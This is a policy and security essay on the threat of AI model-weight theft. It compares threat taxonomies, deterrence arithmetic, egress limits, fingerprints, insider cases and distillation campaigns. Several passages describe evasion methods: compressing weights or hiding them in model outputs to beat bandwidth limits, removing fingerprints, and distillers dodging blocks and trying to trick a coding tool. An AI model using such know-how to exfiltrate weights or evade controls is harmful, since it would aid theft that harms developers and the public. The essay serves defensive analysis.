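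In most of its analysis of states, RAND assumes that a foreign country is trying to steal the weights secretly. But its list of attacks also includes armed break-ins and military takeovers, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep both in their list of 44. RAND warns that companies will have a much harder time if their own country's intelligence services have a history of using state power at home. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centers across the country and held at gunpoint employees who resisted. The soldiers were in their own country, so no foreign army was likely to retaliate. The same raid in another country might have started a war, though it would have needed much the same skills.

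### A bold gang and a cautious service

An armed break-in shows how willingness can make a less capable class of attacker the greater threat. RAND considers it much riskier than sneaking in, because the sponsor doesn't want its agents arrested and their training and equipment make the sponsor easier to identify. Suppose an armed raid on a data center would succeed 80% of the time for an OC4 service and 50% for an OC3 gang. If the service has a 5% chance of being willing to try it and the gang a 60% chance, the chance of a successful raid is 4% from the service and 30% from the gang.

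Ordinary thieves sometimes use such methods. RAND's example of an armed break-in took place at a data facility in Chicago, where intruders incapacitated the guard and stole server equipment worth thousands of dollars. It was the facility's fourth break-in in two years.

A cautious service can hire people with less to lose for some jobs it wouldn't risk doing itself. RAND notes that capable attackers can anonymously pay local criminals to enter a poorly guarded building, at almost no risk to themselves. They can also use a false identity to recruit an employee, so that the employee can't expose the real sponsor. This makes the service more like the gang, at least for simple jobs. It works less well for a raid that needs trained people, because few of them can be hired anonymously.

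The reversed order does no harm if the company has already protected itself against the gang. A company at SL4 has all the SL3 measures, so it is covered as long as the defense against the gang's method appears at SL3 or below. Sometimes that defense appears only at a higher level. RAND observes that even minor criminals can find out where someone lives and threaten to stab them, but in its summary of the levels, protection for executives and staff who handle sensitive material first appears at SL5.

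SL3 limits what such a threat can achieve. If sensitive access needs several people's approval, one frightened engineer can't hand over the weights alone. The gang would have to threaten several people, any of whom might call the police. Still, a company that aims for SL3 and has reason to expect a violent gang should probably protect its staff before it adds the rest of SL5's protections.

### Why planners want one ranking

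RAND acknowledges that its scale is a simplification. The scale combines attackers' funding, expertise, workforce, existing access and infrastructure into one number, and doesn't list willingness to be caught among these factors. RAND tells readers to find the class that fits best and to adjust their protection where the attackers they expect differ from that class.

RAND has a good reason for wanting security levels. Several AI companies have published policies that promise stronger security as their models become more dangerous, and keeping that promise requires a way to rank security. General security frameworks have moved toward letting each organization define its own requirements, and RAND worries that organizations will then reach very different ideas of what is enough. That may be acceptable when a company risks only its own money, but the public could also suffer if somebody stole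 a dangerous model.

RAND also deals with unlike attackers in one class by requiring the measures needed against each of them. It groups crime syndicates with insiders at SL3 because defending against either takes a comparable investment, although the measures only partly overlap. If stopping a syndicate takes measures A, B and C and stopping an insider takes B, C and D, a company at SL3 needs all four. The same approach could cover bold and cautious attackers, provided that whoever draws up the list of measures considers the bold ones.

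A single ranking of attackers works best for a company that has put in place all of a security level's measures. A company with only some of them has to decide what to add next, and the ranking doesn't show which of the missing measures would stop an attacker who ignores alarms. RAND's experts agreed more on what each level should contain than on which measures mattered most.

### Intel's library

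Intel took a different approach. Casey's 2007 library describes 22 typical "threat agents", from government spies to untrained employees, using eight attributes: intent, access, outcome, limits, resources, skill, objective and visibility. Besides visibility, which records whether an attacker means to stay hidden, the "limits" attribute bears on willingness. It has four settings:

- **Code of conduct:** the agent follows the law and a professional code, as an auditor does.
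- **Legal:** the agent stays within the law.
- **Extra-legal, minor:** the agent may commit minor, non-violent offenses such as trespass.
- **Extra-legal, major:** the agent takes no account of the law and may use extreme violence.

Since resources and skill have their own entries, the library can include both a small violent gang and a large law-abiding company without anyone ranking them. Intel rates each agent's current threat separately from the agent's attributes and reviews that rating every six months. Casey advises risk managers to choose agents by their attributes rather than their names, because people have fixed ideas about words like "spy".

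But more entries make planning slower. Before the library existed, Intel's assessors might consider spies with dozens of combinations of money and skill, which could add days or weeks to an assessment. Casey therefore limited the library to a small set of types. One manufacturing group estimated that using the library cut its risk assessment time by 30%.

The library also leaves out what an attacker would lose if caught. A gang boss who lives near the victim and one in a safe haven could have identical entries, although the first has more reason to fear the police. Visibility and limits describe how an attacker intends to behave, which helps predict an attack but is little help in judging whether punishment would prevent it.

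Intel originally left out attackers' motives because it thought they wouldn't change its defenses. *Understanding Cyberthreat Motivations to Improve Defense* (Casey, 2015) explains that Intel later changed its mind. A nationalist spy may work quietly for years, while a thrill-seeking vandal makes a noisy attack and soon moves on. Attackers who want notoriety may do extreme damage because they don't need secrecy, but they ignore targets that wouldn't bring them attention.

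Intel's experience is evidence that recording such traits can change a defender's plans, though Casey gives no figures on whether the changed plans stopped more attacks. He found that an organization's motive can differ from its members' motives, and that the members' motives strongly affect what the attack looks like. A single entry for a whole gang could therefore be wrong about the member who carries out the attack.

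### Sandia's eight levels

Sandia, a US government research laboratory, tried to record commitment separately and still produce a ranking. In *Categorizing Threat* (2007), Duggan, Thomas and colleagues wanted intelligence agencies to be able to warn power companies about an attacker without revealing secrets. An agency could tell a company to prepare for a Level 4 threat without naming the group.

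Their matrix has seven columns. Three describe commitment (intensity, stealth and time) and four describe resources (technical staff, computer knowledge, knowledge of physical attacks, and access). Level 1 is the most dangerous and Level 8 the least. These four rows show how the ranking works:

| Level | Intensity | Stealth | Time | Technical staff | Computer knowledge | Physical knowledge | Access |
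|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | High | Years to decades | Hundreds | High | High | High |
| 4 | Medium | High | Weeks to months | Tens | High | Medium | Medium |
| 5 | High | Medium | Weeks to months | Tens | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 8 | Low | Low | Days to weeks | Ones | Low | Low | Low |

Intensity covers an attacker's determination and passion as well as what it is willing to risk. An attacker with high intensity accepts any consequence, including the deaths of its own members. One with medium intensity accepts prison but usually not death, and one with low intensity accepts neither. A bolder attacker can still rank lower. Level 5 attackers are bolder than Level 4 attackers but rank below them because they are less stealthy and know less about computers.

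Stealth is listed among the commitment columns, but Duggan and colleagues define it as the ability to keep a necessary level of secrecy, not the wish to. An earlier report from the same laboratory, *Generic Threat Profiles* (Duggan, 2005), had already changed the definition from the secrecy an attacker intends to the secrecy the attack needs in order to succeed. The 2005 definition is probably the most useful one for a defender, because it shows whether an early alarm would ruin the attacker's plan. That report also defines intensity more directly in terms of capture: at the low level, members won't risk being caught, and at the medium level they may go to prison.

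The matrix loses much of this information when somebody has to choose a level. Duggan and colleagues say to use the level with the most similar profile. A huge, patient intelligence service might match Level 1 in every column except intensity, which is low because it won't accept arrests. It would still be assigned Level 1, so a power company that receives only the number would prepare for fanatics. Two reckless young hackers with high intensity and medium computer knowledge who otherwise match Level 8 would be assigned Level 8, whose members supposedly won't accept any bad consequences.

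Duggan and colleagues make such mistakes more likely by assuming that attackers with more technical staff necessarily have greater intensity, and that very small groups won't have high intensity because they are unlikely to sacrifice themselves. Both assumptions fit poorly with their own aim of defining attributes that don't depend on each other. The first also fits poorly with the SolarWinds hackers, who had a state's resources and passed up thousands of victims, apparently to stay hidden.

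Judging intensity from an attack is hard too. In 2007, after Estonia moved a Soviet war memorial, attackers flooded the websites of its ministries, banks and newspapers with traffic. Duggan and colleagues assume high intensity because the attacks lasted so long and because of what set them off. But many came from ordinary computers, whose owners could follow instructions posted on Russian-language websites. If those people expected no punishment, they could keep going for months without being willing to risk anything.

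### When a separate entry changes a decision

Recording willingness separately is worth the effort only if it would change what the defender does. Suppose a company expects one attempt to steal its model weights, with a 20% chance of success, and can make only one security improvement. Better logs would deter a cautious attacker but have no effect on a bold one. A limit on how fast data can leave would halve the chance of success for either attacker.

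The limit reduces the chance of theft to 10% whether the attacker is cautious or bold. The logs reduce it to zero if the attacker is cautious, but leave it at 20% if the attacker is bold. The company should therefore buy the logs if it thinks the attacker is less than 50% likely to be bold, and the limit otherwise. It can't make this choice from an OC number, because both attackers could belong to the same class. A rough guess at how likely the attacker is to be bold would be enough, as long as it isn't too close to 50%.

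The entry would matter less to a company that can afford both improvements, or that has decided to stop every attacker in a class regardless of what they fear. Such a company can assume that every attacker is bold. It may spend more than it needs to, but misjudging an attacker's character won't leave it unprotected.

Willingness to be caught also depends on the target and the moment, so a permanent label for each country or gang would soon be out of date. RAND's classes already describe operations, so a company could add a note to them such as "would continue after an alarm" or "would use violence". Leaving the note blank where it wouldn't affect a decision would avoid Intel's problem of too many combinations.

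Such a note would also affect how a company tests its defenses. SL3 calls for regular tests by people who try to break in. If the company ends each test at the first alarm and counts the alarm as a success, it assumes a real attacker would leave. To prepare for an attacker who would stay, it should let the testers continue until they reach the weights or somebody removes them from the network.

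## Who would risk exposure to steal AI model weights, and what would stop them?

The weights of a leading AI model are very expensive to produce, but they fit on a few hard drives, and the company can't take back a stolen copy. They also lose value quickly, since a better model usually comes out within months. A thief may therefore decide that one copy is worth losing all his tools and access routes, or he may protect his access so that he can take the next model too.

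### One loud theft or several quiet ones

A leak in 2023 showed how little an owner can do once model weights are public. Meta had offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. About a week after Meta announced the model, somebody posted the weights as a public download. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them.

Suppose a thief has a way into a company that will finish four models over the next two years, each worth 100 to him. He could copy the current one at full speed, which works 80% of the time but always sets off an alarm and ends his access, so it is worth 80 on average. Or he could copy each model quietly, which works only half the time but may leave his access intact. If his access has an 80% chance of surviving from one model to the next, the quiet approach is worth 50 + 40 + 32 + 26, or about 148. If that chance is only 30%,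 the quiet approach is worth about 71, and he does better copying the current model at full speed.

In this example, the thief should stay quiet as long as his access has at least about a 40% chance of lasting until the next model. Threat hunting that shortens intrusions could lower that chance below 40% and lead him to copy the weights quickly, even at the risk of being noticed. That would leave a company worse off if it had nothing in place to stop a fast copy.

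The fast copy also becomes more attractive if one model matters much more than its successors. If the current model could speed up AI research, it might be worth 1,000 while later ones are still worth 100. The fast copy is then worth 800 and the quiet approach about 598, even when access is durable.

Most models aren't like that, and some may hardly be worth stealing. The ai.rud.is security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) offers the opinion that GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, is as capable as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers by invitation only. If that is right, someone who stole Mythos 5 would have taken a large risk to get little more than they could have downloaded for free.

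### Who might try?

A government that wants to use a stolen model in secret still has a lot to lose if the owner discovers the theft later. Suppose its spies want the model to find flaws in a rival's software. If the model's owner learns of the theft, it can run the same model on that software and repair the flaws first. Logs and threat hunters could therefore deter this thief even if they would take months to discover the theft.

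A government in an open AI race is harder to deter. If its leaders believe a rival is about to gain a decisive military or economic lead, losing a trade agreement seems minor by comparison, so they need to keep the theft secret only until they have copied the weights.

An extortionist would have trouble ransoming stolen weights because the company couldn't check whether he had deleted his copy. Suppose publication of the weights would cost the company $1 billion, and the company thinks publication is 90% likely if it refuses to pay and 60% likely if it pays. Paying would reduce its expected loss by $300 million, so it should pay no more than that. That is still an enormous ransom, but a gang would also have to weigh the attention it would attract. The ransomware gang DarkSide closed within days after its attack on a fuel pipeline drew a response from the White House, and stealing weights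 might well provoke a stronger reaction. A gang could avoid negotiating with the company by selling the weights to a government, but then it would need secrecy as much as a spy does.

An activist who wants everyone to have the model needs neither a buyer nor the computers to run it. He plans only to publish the weights, so discovery of the theft afterwards doesn't harm him unless police can connect the upload to his real name. He may also do more damage than the other thieves, because once the weights are public, even governments too cautious to risk a break-in can download them.

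Activists and extortionists have usually lacked the skill to steal model weights, but that may be changing. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse of the company's models from December 2025 through August 2026. It concludes that AI has closed the gap in labor and tools between state-sponsored operations and individual operators. If so, thieves who don't mind being noticed are gaining skills that used to belong mostly to intelligence services, which try to avoid notice.

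### Making a bold thief wait 1,000 days

A company can make even these thieves care about detection by limiting how fast data can leave its network. Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte and the company has a 0.5% chance each day of noticing an intruder.

| Speed of copying | Time needed for one terabyte | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | Almost 100% |
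| 100 gigabytes a day | 10 days | 95% |
| 10 gigabytes a day | 100 days | 61% |
| 1 gigabyte a day | 1,000 days | Less than 1% |

If data can leave the network at 10 gigabits a second, an activist can set off alarms and still finish copying the model before anyone reads the alerts. If the limit is one gigabyte a day, copying the model takes almost three years, and he has to stay hidden the whole time. He still has no reason to fear being identified, but if he is noticed and stopped on day 400, he will have less than half the model, which is of little use.

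The limit also works against patient spies because models become outdated quickly. Careto stayed hidden for at least five years, so a skilled service might manage 1,000 days. But a company that replaces its best model every six months would have replaced it about five times before the copy was complete.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists such limits, which it calls "egress bandwidth controls", first among ten measures. It says they make stealing "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect, but it doesn't publish the speed it allows. Anthropic had already included them among the protections against non-state thieves in an earlier report on its ASL-3 standard, the set of safeguards it applies to its more capable models.

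A thief can get around a limit in several ways. He can compress the weights. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 usually makes a model only somewhat worse, and it would cut 1,000 days to 250. He can carry a drive out of the building. If software enforces the limit, he can try to take over that software and switch the limit off, which is why RAND's SL4 calls for limits built into hardware. The weights usually sit in many data centers, so he can also look for the one with the weakest protection. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August 2026 report says security is getting harder partly for this reason, because new computing capacity comes online at providers whose security varies.

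The hardest problem is that an AI company's business requires it to send data out all day. In February 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was generating about 100 billion words a day. At roughly six bytes a word, that is 600 gigabytes of text. A thief who controlled the servers and could disguise weights as 5% of that text would get 30 gigabytes out each day, or a terabyte in about a month.

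*Verifying LLM Inference to Prevent Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) tests a defense against thieves who hide stolen weights in a model's answers. The question and the random numbers used to choose each word almost completely determine the answer, so a separate trusted computer can recompute a sample of answers and check whether the server sent what the model would have produced. Small differences between computers leave some room for hidden data, but in a test on one open model the check slowed a thief more than 200-fold. The check works only if the thief hasn't also taken over the trusted computer.

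### Alarms, decoys and a second signature

Without a data limit, an alarm has to bring a response within minutes. Detection and response can take much longer. In 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model over the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the key worked for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, for about two of them. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and cut it off within 90 minutes.

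Nobody took any weights, and the 90-minute response to the tip was quick. But at 10 gigabits a second, a thief could have copied the one-terabyte model more than six times in 90 minutes. At one gigabyte a day, he would have copied only about 60 megabytes in that time. He would have copied more in the weeks before the tip, though even four weeks at that slower speed would have yielded less than 3% of the model.

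Decoys also become more useful when copying is slow. A company could store several files that look like the weights of its best model. At full speed a thief can take them all and sort them out later, but at one gigabyte a day each wrong choice could waste years. If he can't tell the real file from three decoys, he has a one-in-four chance of picking the right one. He may be able to identify the real file by seeing which one the company's servers load, so the decoys would have to appear to be in use.

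Requiring several people to approve access helps against thieves who bribe or threaten employees. Suppose each employee a spy tries to recruit has an independent 30% chance of reporting him. His risk of exposure is 30% if he needs one recruit but about 66% if he needs three. An intelligence service that fears exposure might give up. A bolder one would still need all three employees to agree.

Requiring a second person's approval works only if that person pays attention. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve requests for access to weights. In a similar check, employees are supposed to review certain commands before the company's coding agent runs them, but Anthropic's February report describes this review as weak against even simple disguises, probably because almost nothing they review is malicious. An approver who has seen 500 honest requests for the weights might not read the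 next one closely. Testers could measure how often that happens by submitting fake requests.

### Recognizing a stolen model

An owner who suspects somebody is running its model can look for a fingerprint, a hidden trait that identifies the model from its answers. One common method is to train the model to give particular answers to secret questions that no ordinary user would ask. The owner then asks the suspect model those questions and checks the replies.

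An owner needs many fingerprint questions, because using one can reveal it to the thief, who can then block it. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, put 24,576 fingerprints into an 8-billion-parameter model without making it noticeably worse. The fingerprints survived ordinary further training.

Fingerprints are harder to preserve when the thief wants to remove them. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) attacked ten recent fingerprinting methods, assuming the thief runs the stolen model and controls what users see. They bypassed all ten while keeping the model useful, so an owner can't clear a suspect just because the fingerprint is missing.

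Fingerprints rely on the thief's fear of being caught more than the other defenses do, because they can only identify a model after it has been stolen. They might deter a company that wants to sell a stolen model in countries where the owner could sue. They can't expose a model that a spy agency runs on an isolated network, because the owner can't query it. An activist who publishes the weights will probably say whose they are, so a fingerprint would add little.

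Watermarks may help trace a leak to one person. In January 2024 somebody posted model weights under the name "Miqu". Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a watermarked version of an older model. A company that gives each recipient a slightly different copy can tell which of them leaked it. Miqu stayed available anyway, but an employee who knows his copy is marked has more reason to fear being caught than an anonymous hacker in another country.

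### Insiders whose names are known

An employee has a manager, an address and often a family nearby, so he is easy to identify once the company notices what he did. Suppose he would gain 5 by stealing and lose 20 if caught, counting his career and his freedom. A chance of being caught above 25% should deter him. If he can move to a safe haven first and so lose only 2, he comes out ahead even if he is certain to be caught.

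Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, came close to making that move. From May 2022 to April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential files to his personal cloud account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese startup and then founded another. He told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

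The 2024 indictment against Ding describes how Google found out. In early December 2023, the company noticed him uploading files while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work and wasn't planning to leave, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. At the end of the month, Google learned that he had presented himself at an investor event in Beijing as the head of his own company. It searched its logs only after that, and found the earlier uploads. FBI agents searched his home on January 6, 2024, the day before he was booked to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

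In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit China's government. Each of the seven trade-secret convictions still carries up to ten years in prison. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* notes that he is appealing. Investigators had identified Ding easily, but prosecutors could not prove that he was tied to a sponsor.

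The ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, yet it went on for about a year. Ding may have misjudged the chance of discovery, or judged it correctly and been unlucky by a day. Careful insiders are less likely to end up in court, so his case can't show how well the threat of prison deters them.

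Ding took designs for the hardware and software that Google uses to train large models, not model weights. A data limit would hardly have slowed him, because two thousand pages of text can fit in far less than a gigabyte. Because weights are so large, they are easier to protect than the knowledge of how to produce them.

A more recent accusation also concerns information that doesn't have to cross a network. Police arrested an OpenAI engineer on October 9, 2026 on suspicion of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives use. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reports that the company saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, so we can't yet draw lessons about motive. But if the accusation is true, the chance of arrest didn't deter someone the police could easily reach.

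In its February report, Anthropic says its ASL-3 protections are not meant to stop "sophisticated insiders". It defines them by access rather than skill, as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The company must rely partly on their honesty and their fear of punishment, and they have more to fear than almost anyone else who might steal the weights.

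### Copying abilities without taking weights

The companies most often accused of copying American models haven't needed to break in. In September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* accused six companies of large-scale distillation: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say that since at least late 2024 these companies have sent American models millions of requests and collected billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). They also think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

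In distillation, a company trains its own model on another model's answers. It copies only the abilities that show in those answers, and it can't run the original model because it never has the weights. Distillation usually breaks the seller's terms of use, whereas stealing weights generally requires breaking into computers or corrupting an employee. The advisory is therefore not evidence that any of these companies would steal weights, but it gives some idea of how companies behave when being caught has few consequences for them.

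According to the agencies, the companies tried to hide where their requests came from. They used "transfer stations", gray-market services that relay requests to get around American companies' bans on users in certain countries. They also went through cloud providers and through resellers whose systems automatically hide who the user is. They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. When a seller blocked one route, their software switched to another by itself. They also tested the answers for signs that the seller had tampered with them. MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

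Distillers may make such efforts to hide simply to keep getting answers, rather than out of the caution of a spy service. A seller that recognizes a distiller closes the account. Losing one account or being publicly named does a distiller little harm. Anthropic publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation in February 2026. The agencies say that Moonshot later used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released after that accusation. If the agencies are right, being named didn't stop Moonshot.

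The advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out in August or September 2025. The agencies may have the period wrong, or they may have combined several campaigns. The mistake is a reason not to rely on the advisory's details, but it doesn't disprove the broader accusation.

The advisory didn't punish anyone, but it told American companies to watch for suspicious accounts, share what they learned with each other, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altered answers make the copied data less valuable, so they can work even against a company that doesn't care about its reputation in Washington.

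Anthropic was already doing something similar. According to ai.rud.is, it shows users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, and has a smaller model rewrite some of the text an agent produces between steps. In Anthropic's tests, these changes clearly reduced what a copying model learned about coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic calls the defenses "not yet highly robust" against someone deliberately trying to bypass them.

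Better defenses against distillation could make weight theft more tempting. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August report argues that as companies check customers more strictly and block distillation, stealing the weights becomes a relatively more attractive way to get a model without safeguards. In an invented example, a company expects a net gain of 30 from distilling a rival's model and 10 from stealing its weights, after allowing for the risk of criminal charges, so it chooses distillation. If better defenses cut the gain from distillation to 5, theft becomes the better choice, even though the company's attitude to risk hasn't changed. A seller that blocks distillation should therefore strengthen the protection of its weights at the same time.

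### How secure are the companies now?

On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic remained highly vulnerable to hackers working for governments. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) says that two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3, the RAND security level meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at that level. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report.

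Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is fair, but an outsider can miss weaknesses as well as protections. Even the company's public account of its protections is incomplete. According to ai.rud.is, the August report lists ten controls on the weights and blacks out caveats on six of them without showing which six.

The objection also doesn't affect the main finding. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) says the company's current protections don't cover sophisticated insiders or government hackers with chains of new zero-days, and that no leading AI developer can yet stop them. Anthropic and its critics therefore agree that a capable government could probably get in, though they may disagree about how well the company would hold off a crime syndicate.

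Anthropic has recommended stronger security than it has achieved. It recommends RAND's SL4 for the whole industry, according to thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic's own February report leaves out state programs that target the company in particular, roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing, and insiders with access to the weights. Like RAND's classes, these exclusions are based on resources, skill and access, and they don't distinguish a government that would leave at the first alarm from one that would keep copying.

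Rosen told the *Financial Times* that to improve their security, the companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, points out that these measures could slow the development of new models. Companies in a race therefore have a reason to put them off. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies "should frankly be required" to do much more.

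There is no publicly confirmed case of an outsider breaking into a leading AI company and taking the weights of its best model. The weights of LLaMA and Miqu leaked through people who already had permission to hold a copy. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology, but didn't reach the systems where the company builds its models, the *New York Times* reported the following year. OpenAI told its employees about the breach but not the public or the FBI.

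The lack of confirmed cases since 2023 makes it unlikely that activists or extortionists have stolen model weights, because an activist would have published them and an extortionist would probably have threatened to. It is weaker evidence about governments. A government using a stolen model in secret would leave no public trace, and the owner would still have its weights and might never notice the theft. We therefore can't rule out that a government has stolen a leading model, perhaps several times.

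### Proposals for deterring theft

The United States has begun to punish companies that benefit from stolen AI technology, as well as the people who take it. In October 2026 it sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to Ding, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). They were his own company, the investment firm MiraclePlus, which backs Chinese startups, and three partnerships connected with MiraclePlus. The law behind the sanctions, signed in January 2023, requires penalties for foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. Americans may no longer invest significant sums in the five entities.

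The sanctions could hurt an investment firm that wants foreign partners, and other investors may now ask more questions about where a startup got its technology. But the sanctions came more than four years after Ding's first upload. By then, a stolen model would be obsolete and its thief would have had all the benefit. Sanctions would also matter little to a spy agency that uses the weights itself and never seeks investors.

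The best-known proposal for deterring governments in an AI race threatens sabotage, a far harsher penalty than losing money. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, first with secret cyberattacks and, if necessary, with physical attacks on data centers. Each country holds back because it knows this. The idea is modeled on nuclear deterrence, in which each side can destroy the other.

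Unlike sanctions, the threat of sabotage doesn't require a rival to prove who stole what, because it is aimed at dangerous projects rather than theft. A government that used stolen weights in a huge new effort to build a stronger model would risk sabotage even if nobody discovered the break-in. That risk might deter the country in an open race, which ordinary penalties would not.

But most uses of stolen weights wouldn't look like a bid for domination. A spy agency could run a stolen model in an ordinary data center to find software flaws, and its rivals would have nothing obvious to attack. The threat of attack may also be hard to believe in smaller cases, since few governments would bomb a data center over a copied file. And a country that fears falling behind might see theft as the safer option, because copying a rival's model closes the gap without the risks of destroying that model.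 A policy that makes countries more afraid of the leader's advantage could therefore give them more reason to steal its weights.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want governments to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and other rogue groups by securing the weights and tracking the specialized chips needed to run the models. Chip controls reduce what a thief gains, whether or not he fears exposure. If a stolen model needs eight chips to run one copy, a thief with 80 chips can run ten copies, while its owner may run many thousands. This limit matters a lot to a government that wants a large automated workforce, but much less to one that needs only a few copies to search for software flaws.

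None of these measures would do much against an activist. Governments can't sanction someone nobody has identified, sabotage can't destroy a file that thousands of people have downloaded, and chip controls don't affect someone who never intends to run the model. Police might find him later, but to protect its weights, the company has to stop him before he finishes copying them.
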